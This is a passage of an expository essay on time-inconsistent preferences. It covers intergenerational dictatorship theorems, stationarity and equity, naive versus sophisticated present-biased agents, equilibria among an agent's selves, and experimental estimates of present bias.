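| yQ | y | y | x | y | x | y | … |

Here xP means x followed by P, and yQ means y followed by Q. P is the alternating sequence x, y, x, y, and so on, and Q is the alternating sequence that starts with y, so P = xQ and Q = yP. Suppose every generation prefers x to y for itself and cares about nothing else. Either the even-numbered generations are decisive or the odd-numbered ones are.

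1. If the even generations are decisive, society ranks Q above P. By stationarity, this ranking survives if we put the same outcome in front of both. Adding x shows that P ranks above xP, and adding y shows that yQ ranks above Q. So society ranks yQ above Q, Q above P and P above xP. But all the even generations prefer xP to yQ, so they are not decisive after all.
2. The odd generations must therefore be decisive, and society ranks P above Q. The same two additions now put xP above P and Q above yQ, so society ranks xP above yQ. The odd generations from the third onwards prefer yQ and do not get their way, so they are not decisive. Everyone else, meaning the first generation and all the even ones, must be.
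3. The odd generations overlap with this last coalition only in the first generation, which is therefore decisive by itself.

### Why no rule meets all the conditions

Ferejohn and Page acknowledged that they had not shown that any such rule exists. Packel proved in 1980 that none does, even without independence or transitivity. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, show that this holds even if society can leave some streams unranked. Their proof uses three of the same streams and one particular set of preferences.

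Suppose the odd generations prefer y for themselves and the even generations prefer x. The first generation's only other concern is the third period. If two streams give it the same outcome, it prefers the one with y in that period.

1. Q gives every generation its favourite outcome and P gives every generation the other one. By weak Pareto, society ranks Q above P.
2. Everyone also prefers xP to P. From the second generation on, xP gives each its favourite and P does not. The first generation gets x in both, so it looks at the third period, where xP has y and P has x. Society therefore ranks xP above P.
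3. Both xP and P begin with x. Removing it leaves P and Q, so by stationarity society ranks P above Q. This contradicts step 1.

Even a dictatorship of the first generation fails here, because society would adopt that generation's strict preferences, which are not stationary. The first generation cares about the third period and ignores the second. Packel solved this by considering only stationary preferences. Society can then copy the first generation's ranking, for example that of an exponential discounter with δ = 0.99. But Packel also proved that, even with this restriction, every rule that meets the other conditions makes the first generation a dictator.

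### Leaving out the first generation

Bossert and Suzumura think the stationarity axiom is at fault. Once the first period is removed from both streams, the remaining outcomes don't concern the first generation, yet its ranking still counts and now applies to outcomes meant for the second generation.

The problem remains when each generation cares only about its own outcome. A rule can then satisfy weak Pareto and stationarity by applying the first generation's taste to every period. Suppose the first generation prefers tea to coffee, the fifth is indifferent, and two streams differ only in which drink the fifth generation gets. No generation prefers either stream, but the rule ranks the one with tea higher. If we require society to be indifferent whenever every generation is, no rule satisfies the axioms.

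Bossert and Suzumura's amended axiom removes the first generation's ranking together with its outcome. If two streams begin with the same outcome, society must rank them the way the same rule, applied to the remaining generations, ranks the rest of the streams. They assume that each generation cares only about its own outcome, and they keep weak Pareto, independence and the indifference condition. They prove that exactly one rule meets these requirements, and they call it the chronological dictatorship. Under this rule, society follows the first generation's strict preference. If the first generation is indifferent, society follows the second, and so on.

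As before, assume that every generation prefers x for itself, so dropping the first generation leaves an identical line of generations. Suppose the first generation is not a dictator, so that all the others together are decisive.

- If the even generations are decisive, society shares their preference for xP over P. Removing the x from both puts P above Q, but the even generations prefer Q.
- If the odd generations are decisive, so is their overlap with everyone after the first, which is the odd generations from the third onwards. They prefer P to xP. Removing the x puts Q above P, but they prefer P.

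Both cases end in a contradiction, so the first generation is a dictator. If it is indifferent between two streams, we can replace its outcome in one stream with its outcome in the other, and every generation will be indifferent to the change. The streams now begin with the same outcome, so we can remove the first period and the first generation, and the second generation becomes the dictator.

Under this rule, a slight preference of the first generation outweighs the ruin of all later ones. This result depends on Arrow's framework, in which the rule uses only how the generations rank streams, not how much they gain or lose. A discounted sum of the generations' utilities would satisfy the amended axiom without a dictator, because removing a term that two sums share does not change which is larger. Adding utilities this way requires society to compare one generation's gains with another's,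 as Pitis notes, and rankings alone give no basis for that comparison.

### What follows for a single agent

A dynamically consistent agent is guided at each step by a ranking that agrees with its first ranking about everything still to come, so the first ranking settles every later choice. This follows directly from what dynamic consistency means, and Pitis calls first-period dictatorship "in a sense" its definition. This dictatorship is harmless for an agent with a constant discount factor, because all its selves agree. It becomes a problem only when the selves' own valuations conflict.

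But the agent can be guided on the first day by a ranking other than its first self's. Pitis suggests that the first-period dictator could be "a benevolent third party" who represents all the periods together. Suppose an agent lives for three days, and each day's self counts all later utility at half weight (β = 0.5, δ = 1). The agent can have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. Today's self values these at 10 and 7.5, so it prefers the 10. Tomorrow's self values them at 0 and 15. An agent guided by the sum of its selves' values compares 10 with 22.5 and waits, against its first self's wishes.

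To stay consistent, this agent has to keep giving weight to its day-1 self's preferences after day 1. Suppose its next choice, on day 2, is between 14 units that day and 10 units on day 3.

| Reward | V_1 | V_2 | V_3 | Sum | Sum without V_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 on day 2 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 10 on day 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

On day 1, the agent plans to take the 14. Bossert and Suzumura's idea that a generation should stop counting once its period has passed is reasonable, but if the agent applies it to its own selves, it drops the first self's valuation on day 2 and switches to the 10. An impartial ranking can be consistent only if the agent keeps counting a valuation that none of its present or future selves holds.

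Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, describe an impartial ranking of this kind for a nation that has discovered oil. It adds up, with fixed weights, the lifetime utilities of all citizens, including the dead and the unborn. This ranking is consistent, but the people alive at any time must set aside their own opinions about how much future generations matter.

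Consistency does not imply stationarity, so an agent can be consistent without being restricted by Ferejohn and Page's theorem. Millner and Heal quote a 1964 paper in which Koopmans and two co-authors warned that their axioms, including stationarity, concern "only one ordering, namely that guiding decisions to be taken in the present". An agent that follows the non-stationary first ranking from the $100 and $110 example for the rest of its life is consistent. Constantine and Patience's household is also consistent, and has no dictator, if it lets their weights change in proportion to their discount factors. Millner and Heal claimed that this is the only way for a weighted sum of values to be consistent, but Ma (2023) gives a counterexample in a correction published under the same title.

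The theorems have two further limits when the voters are the selves of one agent. First, Arrow's conditions require a rule that works for every possible set of preferences, whereas a single agent only needs one that works for its own. Packel's impossibility is an exception because its proof needs just one set of preferences. However, those preferences involve caring about the day after tomorrow and not about tomorrow, which few people do. Second, the theorems need an infinite future. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Arrow's original theorem implies that some period is a dictator, but not that it is the first.

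### Stationarity against equal treatment

It is hard to see why a reasonable agent should have stationary preferences. Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity* that stationarity has no appeal as a norm, since someone who likes wine occasionally, but not two days in a row, violates it without ever disagreeing with their later self.

In *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) object on moral grounds that, for society, stationarity conflicts with treating generations equally. They define equal treatment to mean that swapping the well-being of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse. They measure each generation's well-being on a common scale from 0 to 1, so their argument does not depend on Arrow's restriction to rankings.

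Suppose every generation has a well-being of 0.8 except the first, which has 0.5. Under equal treatment, it is just as good if the second generation has the 0.5 instead. By stationarity, we can put a generation at 0.8 in front of both streams, so it is also just as good if the third generation has the 0.5. By repeating this step, we can move the 0.5 as far into the future as we like without changing the stream's value. But if value is continuous and every generation's well-being matters, stationarity also implies that changes in the distant future have almost no effect on that value. The stream with the 0.5 must therefore be as good as one in which everyone has 0.8, even though one generation is worse off.

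These assumptions are stronger than they need to be. Basu and Mitra had already shown in 2003 that a numerical measure of a stream's value cannot treat generations equally if any gain to any generation must raise the measure. To show that stationarity also conflicts with equal treatment, Asheim and colleagues assume much less. They require that added well-being never makes a stream worse, that a stream in which everyone is equally well off gets worse if the first generation loses something, and that the measure meets a very weak continuity condition. A measure can meet these requirements and treat generations equally, but they prove that it cannot then be stationary. With the stronger assumptions, they also prove that a finite stretch of early generations decides the comparison between any two streams that settle down in the long run.

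Asheim and colleagues conjectured that their theorem would hold even without the continuity condition. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (2026) disproves this with a counterexample. The counterexample lists the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order and counts how many generations in each stream fall below each number. The better stream is the one with fewer generations below the first number at which the counts differ. Swapping generations does not change the counts, and a shared first generation adds the same amount to both streams' counts. But the order of the list is arbitrary, and a single extra generation below the first number outweighs any number of generations below the later ones, so this is not a plausible way to judge the future. The measure also jumps at every rational level of well-being, which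 the continuity condition forbids, so the original theorem still stands.

Several proposals for justice between generations give up stationarity instead. One is to discount by rank rather than by date, so that the worst-off generation gets the most weight whenever it lives. Another is maximin, which ranks streams by their worst-off generation alone. If the first generation has 0.2, maximin ranks a future at 0.5 and one at 0.9 equally, but it ranks the 0.9 higher once we remove the first generation. A planner who wants to stay consistent must therefore keep counting the generation at 0.2 after it has died, and will be indifferent between all futures in which nobody falls below that level.

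A planner who instead looks only at the generations still to come will prefer the 0.9, but may depart from earlier plans. Asheim and colleagues do not think this is irrational. They argue that a rational planner will foresee such changes of mind and choose the best plan that later planners will follow.

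## What happens when each period chooses for itself?

When an agent's selves disagree and nothing binds the later ones, each self controls only its own step, and its choice depends on what it expects later selves to do. Strotz in 1955 and the economist Robert Pollak in 1968 described two extreme cases. A naive agent expects its later selves to follow its present plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what they will actually choose and picks its best action given that prediction.

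### A task with four possible dates

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares the two agents on a task that each must do once. Each has to write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film at the cinema. The films get better every week, so writing the report means giving up 3 units of utility on the first Saturday, 5 on the second, 8 on the third and 13 on the fourth. The benefit comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, they give any later loss half the weight of a loss today.

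Someone without present bias would write the report on Saturday 1, when it requires the least sacrifice. We can find what a sophisticated person does by working backwards from the last Saturday.

1. On Saturday 4 they have no choice, and the report costs 13.
2. On Saturday 3, writing costs 8 and leaving it to Saturday 4 costs 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so they would wait.
3. On Saturday 2, writing costs 5. They know that they would not write on Saturday 3, so the alternative is Saturday 4, at 6.5. They write the report.
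4. On Saturday 1, writing costs 3. If they wait they will write on Saturday 2, which costs 2.5 as seen from now, so they wait.

The sophisticated person therefore writes the report on Saturday 2. A naive person also waits on Saturday 1, planning to write on Saturday 2. But when Saturday 2 comes, they expect to write on Saturday 3 instead, because they count that as a loss of 0.5 × 8 = 4, compared with 5 for writing now. On Saturday 3 they compare a loss of 8 now with 6.5 for writing on Saturday 4, and wait again. They end up writing on Saturday 4 and miss the best film. The two people have identical preferences, and on Saturday 2 they differ only in what they predict about Saturday 3.

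Only the sophisticated person has a reason to seek commitment, since the naive one sees nothing to guard against.

### When foresight makes things worse

Suppose the person instead has a coupon for one of the four films and cannot afford any others. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and this time the pleasure is immediate. Without present bias, they would wait for the last film. A naive person passes up the first two, because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5, but gives in to the third. A sophisticated person knows that they would give in on Saturday 3. On Saturday 2, the third film would be worth only 4 to them, so they would take the second, worth 5. They foresee this on Saturday 1, when the second film is worth only 2.5, so they use the coupon on the first and worst film.

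O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. The players expect to betray each other in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

In both examples the sophisticated person acts before the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one, whatever the costs and rewards. A naive person acts only if today looks better than every later date, but a sophisticated person acts if today looks better than the one later date on which they would otherwise act.

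Sophistication can even make a present-biased person do an unpleasant task too early. Suppose someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, but they will miss televised sport worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. Without present bias they would choose Saturday, for a net gain of 10. With β = 0.5, they halve all later values, including the paper's payoff. On Saturday they would value writing that day at 9 − 8 = 1 and writing on Sunday at half of 18 − 13, or 2.5, so they would wait until Sunday. On Friday they foresee this and write the paper at once, because doing so is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to them and writing on Sunday is worth only 2.5. The result is a worse paper.

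### Small biases and small mistakes

Even a mild present bias can do a lot of harm when an agent acts on it repeatedly. Suppose β = 0.9, and a task takes 1 unit of effort on the first day and 10 per cent more with each day of delay, with a deadline on day 50. Waiting a day multiplies the perceived effort by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so a naive agent puts the task off until the deadline, when it takes 107 units. A sophisticated agent would accept one day of delay but not two, since 0.9 × 1.1² = 1.09. It does the task on day 2, with 1.1 units of effort.

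If the amounts are rewards, the sophisticated agent does worse. Each of its selves knows that the next one would take the reward, and waiting a day is worth only 0.99 of today's reward, so the agent takes 1 unit on day 1. The naive agent waits until day 49 and collects 97. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that, if costs and rewards are bounded, a small bias can severely harm only naive agents when costs are immediate and only sophisticated agents when rewards are immediate.

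An agent can also know that it is biased but underestimate the bias. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that even the slightest underestimate can do as much harm as complete naivety. Suppose the agent with the growing cost believes that its β will be 0.91 from tomorrow, when it will really be 0.9. Since 0.91 × 1.1 is just above 1, it expects to do the task tomorrow. It expects this every day, so it keeps delaying and ends up with a cost of 107. How small a mistake must be to make no difference depends on the task, and any mistake, however small, will do serious harm on some task.

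More self-knowledge does not always move an agent steadily towards the sophisticated outcome. In the report example, Sarver finds that a person whose true β is 0.5 writes on Saturday 4 if they believe their future β will be 0.625 or more, and on Saturday 2 if they believe it will be below about 0.615. Between these values they write on Saturday 1, because they expect that otherwise they would skip Saturday 2 and write on Saturday 3. The loss of 8 from writing on Saturday 3, halved by their true β, is still more than the loss of 3 from writing on Saturday 1.

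The sophisticated agent can also behave oddly. If you count back from the deadline in the fifty-day task, its selves alternate between acting and waiting. A deadline on day 51 would therefore make it act on day 1 instead of day 2. Sarver suspects that this pattern is an artefact of a fixed deadline and known costs, since a later model with uncertainty and no deadline gives a steady threshold for acting.

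A naive agent that faces the same task repeatedly may learn from earlier rounds. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, model an agent that expects its later selves to do what they did in the previous round. With four dates, it becomes fully sophisticated after at most two rounds. In the report example, the person first learns that they would leave the report until Saturday 4, so they write it on Saturday 1. They then learn that if they waited, they would write it on Saturday 2, so from then on they wait. The second lesson leaves them 2 units a round worse off. The model assumes that they learn what they would have done on Saturdays they never reached with the report unwritten, which would be hard in practice.

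### Equilibrium among selves

According to *Investment and Consumption without Commitment* (2007), Pollak, Peleg and Yaari, and Goldman developed Strotz's idea into a game whose players are the agent's selves. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game if no self, at any step and after any history, can raise its V_t by changing its own action while later selves follow the policy. The condition covers situations that never arise, such as an unwritten report on Saturday 3, because what the agent would do in them affects what it does earlier.

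An agent that follows an equilibrium may make choices that no single valuation of the future would produce. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an example. An agent can take 4 units now and nothing later, or 1 unit now, 1 at the next step and 3 at the one after. Its present self gives these three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2, so it prefers the second option by 9 to 8. But suppose that, after the agent takes the first 1 unit, its next self could also take 3 units at once and nothing afterwards. The next self gives the last two steps the weights 3 and 1, so it would take the 3 units, which it values at 9, over continuing, which it values at 6. The present self values that outcome at only 5, so it takes the 4 units now. If the next self could take only 1 unit instead of 3, it would continue, and the present self would choose the second option. The agent's choice between the first two options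 therefore depends on a third option that it never takes.

If there is a last step, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards. Without one, it has nowhere to start. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step and rewards in the far future hardly affect any self's value. They remove all rewards after step n, solve the shortened problem backwards, and repeat this for larger and larger n. There are only finitely many ways to act at step 1, so infinitely many of these solutions must agree on it. Infinitely many of those must also agree on step 2, and so on. The resulting policy is an equilibrium of the original problem, because if some self could gain by departing from it, a self could also gain by departing from the solution to one of the shortened problems, which is impossible because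 those solutions are equilibria.

Lattimore and Hutter's result that nearly consistent agents lose little follows from an exact limit on how much a naive agent can lose by ignoring the game between its selves. By the first self's measure, this loss is at most the sum of the differences between each self's weights and the next self's. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting and δ = 1, neighbouring selves disagree about only one step, which the earlier weights by β and the later by 1. If β = 0.99 and no step is worth more than 1 unit, the agent can therefore lose at most about 0.01 units per step, or 1 unit over a hundred steps. Lattimore and Hutter also show that the loss comes very close to the limit for some discount functions.

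### More than one equilibrium

The agent from the earlier example can stop for a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, and it looks only one step ahead. At each step, the current self continues if it expects the next self to stop, because the next reward is larger. It stops if it expects the next self to continue, because otherwise it sees no reward within its horizon. Stopping and continuing therefore alternate, and there are exactly two equilibria. In one, the agent would stop at every odd step, so it receives 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it would stop at every even step, so it receives 2/3 at step 2.

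The first self prefers the second equilibrium and could act on that preference by continuing. But the self at step 2 has the same reason to prefer an equilibrium in which the self at step 3 stops. Sarver points out that an agent that switches between equilibria in this way can procrastinate forever, even if it is sophisticated. Every self expects its successor to stop, and each of these expectations belongs to some equilibrium. To rule this out, the selves have to hold the same beliefs about what later selves will do. Lattimore and Hutter know of no good general account of how the selves should choose one equilibrium, and see this as another reason to give agents consistent discount functions.

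Models of saving with no final date have the same difficulty. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) finds several equilibria when successive governments each decide how much a nation saves, and attributes this to the governments' inability to coordinate their beliefs. In such models, two people with the same wealth and preferences may save different amounts because they have different expectations about their own future behavior.

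### An equilibrium that is bad for every self

The selves can also share the same correct beliefs and still reach an outcome that none of them likes. The classic example is in Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), where the players are generations. As *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) explains, Phelps and Pollak call a generation's altruism perfect if it weighs its own consumption against the next generation's just as it weighs any later generation's against the one after that. This is the case β = 1. With β below 1, each generation favours itself, as a present-biased person's selves do.

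Suppose a person lives off their wealth W, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 a year. Their utility is the logarithm of what they consume, so a 10 per cent rise is worth the same to them at any level. The present self consumes a fraction a of its wealth, and each later self consumes a fraction b. If the rest earns a constant return that multiplies it by R each year, wealth after k years is R^k(1 − a)(1 − b)^{k−1}W. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the value of the future splits into a part that depends on a, a part that depends on b, and a constant:

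V = [ln a + 13.3 ln(1 − a)] + 13.3 [ln b + 19 ln(1 − b)] + constant

The total weight on all future years is βδ/(1 − δ) = 13.3, and δ/(1 − δ) = 19. The expression ln x + m ln(1 − x) is largest when 1/x = m/(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(1 + m). We can now use this formula to find three rates.

- The present self's best rate for itself has m = βδ/(1 − δ), so a = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ) = 0.05/0.715, or about 7.0 per cent.
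- Its preferred rate for its successors has m = δ/(1 − δ), so b = 1 − δ, or 5 per cent.
- If it has to choose one rate c for everyone, itself included, V becomes 14.3 ln c + 266 ln(1 − c) plus the constant. Then m = 266/14.3 = 18.6, and c is about 5.1 per cent.

Each self does best by consuming 7.0 per cent, whatever fraction it expects its successors to consume, so everyone consuming 7.0 per cent is an equilibrium. But every self would prefer that everyone, itself included, consumed 5.1 per cent. Cutting its own rate from 7.0 to 5.1 per cent is as bad for a self as losing 0.3 per cent of its wealth, while the same cut by all its successors is as good for it as having 6.4 per cent more wealth. Later selves also benefit from inheriting more.

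Foresight makes no difference here. A naive person expects their later selves to consume 5 per cent and a sophisticated one expects 7.0, but both consume 7.0 per cent today. Pollak proved in 1968 that this holds for logarithmic utility with any discount function. *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends the result to people who dislike uneven consumption more or less than logarithmic utility implies. Sophisticated people save more than naive ones if they dislike it more, and less if they dislike it less. The discount function doesn't affect which of the two saves more. The result no longer holds in general if the person has a risky income or cannot borrow freely.

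### Why the selves cannot simply agree

Every self would like an agreement to consume 5.1 per cent, but each would do better to break it when its turn comes. If its successors are going to keep to 5.1 per cent anyway, a self that consumes 7.0 per cent instead gains the equivalent of 0.3 per cent of its wealth. The earlier selves who kept the agreement have already saved, and they cannot take their savings back or punish anyone. Two people could sign a contract and go to court, but here only the present self can enforce the agreement.

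Later selves can enforce restraint if their behaviour depends on what earlier selves did. Suppose each self consumes 5.1 per cent if all earlier selves did, and 7.0 per cent otherwise. This policy is an equilibrium. A self that lapses gains 0.3 per cent but loses 6.4 per cent because its successors stop restraining themselves, so it keeps to 5.1. After a lapse, consuming 7.0 per cent is each self's best choice, so the later selves would carry out the threat.

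The punishment can be temporary. A self that lapses gains the equivalent of 0.33 per cent of its wealth. It loses 0.31 per cent if its first successor also consumes 7.0 per cent, and another 0.30 per cent if the second does too. Two years of overspending after each lapse are therefore enough to deter it, but one year is slightly too short.

The first condition for this kind of policy to work is that there is no known last step. A final self has no successors who could punish it for lapsing, so the self before it has nothing to lose by lapsing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self, as it did with the cinema coupon. Groneck and colleagues note that their model, in which savers have finite lives, has only one equilibrium.

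The selves must also know what their predecessors did and respond to it. Many economists exclude this by assumption. For instance, in *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency*, Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2023) consider only strategies that depend on the date and present wealth. They justify this partly by the random shocks in their model, which prevent a generation from inferring what earlier generations did from its own wealth.

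Finally, the selves must carry out the punishment after a lapse, even though it hurts them and they would all prefer to return to 5.1 per cent at once. If a self expects them to return at once, it can lapse without losing anything. Some economists therefore look for equilibria that the players would not want to renegotiate later, and Ekeland and Lazrak use a local version of this test to select one of their equilibria.

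### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people hold themselves to their plans in much this way, by adopting personal rules such as never drinking before dinner. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite him for the idea that a person's inner disagreements can lead to a kind of bargaining. Someone with a personal rule treats today's choice as a precedent. If they break the rule today, they expect to break it again, so each choice puts the whole series at stake.

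This can reverse the choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, taking the $100 today is worth 100 − 87.1 = 12.9 more to the person than waiting. Suppose they will face the same choice every 30 days indefinitely, and expect to wait in future only if they wait today. Waiting next time is worth 0.8 × 0.99^30 × (0.99 × 110 − 100) = 5.3 to them now, and the three times after that are worth 3.9, 2.9 and 2.1. These four already add up to 14.2, more than 12.9, so the person waits.

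The calculation depends on today's choice affecting later ones. If the person would wait next month whatever they did today, they would do better to take the $100 now and start being patient next month. Expecting today's choice to affect later ones is enough to make it do so, because a person who has lost faith in their rule has no reason to follow it. This reliance on faith also makes rules fragile, because a person who can call today an exception, perhaps because it is their birthday, can take the $100 without losing faith in the rule, but may find another exception next month.

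Personal rules can also hold people to plans that are too strict. In the savings example, the threat of a permanent return to consuming 7.0 per cent of wealth each year can sustain any constant rate from about 3.6 per cent upwards. A person could therefore keep consuming only 4 per cent a year. Each of their selves would prefer that they all consume 5.1 per cent, but fears that consuming any more than 4 per cent would trigger the return to 7.0.

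## Do people's preferences reverse, and do people want to be held to earlier plans?

In 1974, George Ainslie published an experiment testing self-control in pigeons. A pigeon could peck a key to get a little grain at once, or leave the key alone and get more grain a few seconds later. Most pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour, which lit up earlier and, if pecked, stopped the first key from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons regularly pecked the new key, and so made themselves wait for the larger reward. They ignored it when pecking it did not stop the first key from appearing.

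Early studies of people mostly used questions about money. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want in a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which correspond to discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent a year. An exponential discounter would have used the same rate each time. The questions were hypothetical, partly because Thaler doubted that anyone would believe an experimenter's promise to pay in five years.

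### Asking once and asking twice

Thaler's subjects gave all their answers on one day, so the answers show only that their preferences were not stationary. To test whether those preferences were consistent over time, Thaler would have had to ask about the same dates again on a later day. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, point out that most later studies of present bias have also asked people only once.

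In a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, 200 people chose a snack to receive a week later. When the day came, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again, and far more of them picked something unhealthy. However, people who were hungry when they chose in advance also picked more unhealthy snacks, so both appetite and delay affected their choices.

Halevy tested stationarity and consistency on the same people, first-year students at the University of British Columbia. On the first day, each student went through a list of choices that showed how much they would need next week to give up $100 now. A second list put both payments four weeks further away. Four weeks later, the students filled in the first list again. If a student's first two answers matched, their preferences were stationary. If the second and third matched, the student was consistent, because both concerned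 the same two dates. The results for 117 students were:

| First-day answers | Kept to their answer four weeks later | Changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Same for now and later (stationary) | 41 | 25 |
| Different for now and later | 15 | 36 |

A researcher who asked only on the first day and used stationarity to judge consistency would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students. About 48 per cent were consistent, or 60 per cent if we ignore differences of a dollar. Of the 61 who changed their answer, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient, a split that could plausibly be due to chance. Half of the 37 who became less patient had at some point refused every later payment on the list, even $110, which suggests they were short of cash.

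In this experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's earlier or later answer would count, so a cautious student might have given the same answer twice to avoid the gamble. Halevy therefore ran a second version with 59 students, who did not know they would choose again and whose pay depended only on their last answers. In this version, 42 per cent were consistent, a share not much lower than before.

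### Work instead of money

Money may be a poor way to measure impatience, because people don't have to spend it on the day they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can take whichever payment is worth more at the interest rate they face and still spend when they like. Their choices then reflect that rate rather than how they discount utility.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) avoided this problem in *Working Over Time* by asking people to schedule work, which they could not borrow or save. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, to transcribe rows of blurry Greek letters and play short games of Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, the subjects divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. Depending on the exchange rate, each task done in week 2 saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, with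 the first batch due that day, they divided the tasks again. A computer then picked one decision from the two weeks to carry out. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the subjects were choosing only when to work.

The 80 subjects in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose in advance, and 24.1 when they chose on the day. Augenblick and colleagues estimated the subjects' β at 0.89 for work and between 0.97 and 0.99 for money. A person's β for work did not predict their β for money (the correlation was −0.05). If these estimates are right, it is misleading to treat β as a fixed trait of a person.

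Halevy objects that the subjects made their first decisions in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the date. In a replication that removed one of the other features Halevy criticises, early and late decisions differed significantly only at high exchange rates.

Cheung and colleagues also found reversals with money. In a working-paper version of their 2022 study, people took 7 per cent more money on the earlier date when they decided on that date than when they decided in advance. For food, the difference was 4.2 per cent. They suggest that earlier studies may have missed present bias because their participants had higher incomes and fewer problems with self-control. But people on low incomes are also more likely to run out of cash, which can have the same effect on their choices. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) concludes from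 a field experiment that when people have trouble borrowing, a failure of stationarity or consistency is not enough by itself to identify hyperbolic discounting.

### How large is present bias?

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of β from studies in which people divided money or work between two dates. About 77 per cent were below 1. The averages were close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work. Less precise studies tended to report more present bias, as one would expect if researchers were less likely to publish results that showed none. After correcting for this, Imai and colleagues still put β near 1 for money and at 0.90 to 0.93 for work.

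*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is newer and covers more methods and more kinds of reward. It combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for all other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). Present bias for work was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume, such as food.

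The average β for money, 0.94, is closer to 1 than the 0.8 in the example of $100 now or $110 tomorrow. With that β and δ = 0.99, the $110 is worth about $102 today, so the average person would choose to wait for it both in advance and on the day. They would reverse their choice only if the later payment were between about $101 and $107. With β = 0.75, the range would extend to $135. People can also differ widely from the average. In the study by Augenblick and colleagues, 56 per cent of people were present-biased about work, but 29 per cent were biased in the opposite direction and did more work on the day than they had planned.

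The estimates also depend on what counts as "now". Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies where people received the immediate reward before leaving than in studies where they received it later the same day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours removed much of the bias. A model with one time step per day may therefore miss much of the bias.

### Other reasons for reversals

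A liking for certainty, as well as present bias, could also cause these patterns. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between a certain payment soon and a later one with an 80 per cent chance of being paid. People favoured the earlier payment. When the experimenters halved both chances, to 50 and 40 per cent, people became more patient. Someone who maximised expected utility would have made the same choice in both cases, because the later payment was 80 per cent as likely as the earlier one each time. A reward available now is usually certain, while two distant rewards are both uncertain, so people who give extra weight to certainty will look present-biased.

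Reddinger (2025) tested this idea by asking workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They made this choice twice, first two days before the first workday and again just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the workers knew for certain that their choice would take effect. Most experiments of this kind put only one of each participant's many decisions into effect. In the study by Augenblick and colleagues, for example, each decision made on the day had a 9 per cent chance of counting. Reddinger's finding suggests that such experiments underestimate present bias, though it does not show whether people are drawn to immediacy or to certainty.

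Reversals could also come from poor foresight. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that cares equally about all dates but can only guess how good a future event will be. Its guesses are noisier for more distant events, so it relies less on them and more on what such events are usually worth. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, and such events are usually worth about zero, the agent's average estimate is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αt). This is the hyperbolic discount function, with α measuring how noisy the guesses are.

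For instance, suppose α = 0.2 a day and the agent can have a treat worth 100 on day 30 or one worth 110 on day 31. On day 0 it values them at 14.3 and 15.3 on average, so it prefers to wait. On day 30 it values them at 100 and 91.7, so it takes the first. It makes the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter, but it doesn't want to commit in advance, because it expects to know more on day 30 than on day 0.

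Gabaix and Laibson support this explanation with a 2015 study of monkeys by Blanchard and Hayden. The monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task, but they hardly discounted at all in a foraging-like task with the same delays. Ainslie's pigeons may also have been somewhat confused by the delay, although confusion alone would not explain why three of them learned to block the tempting key.

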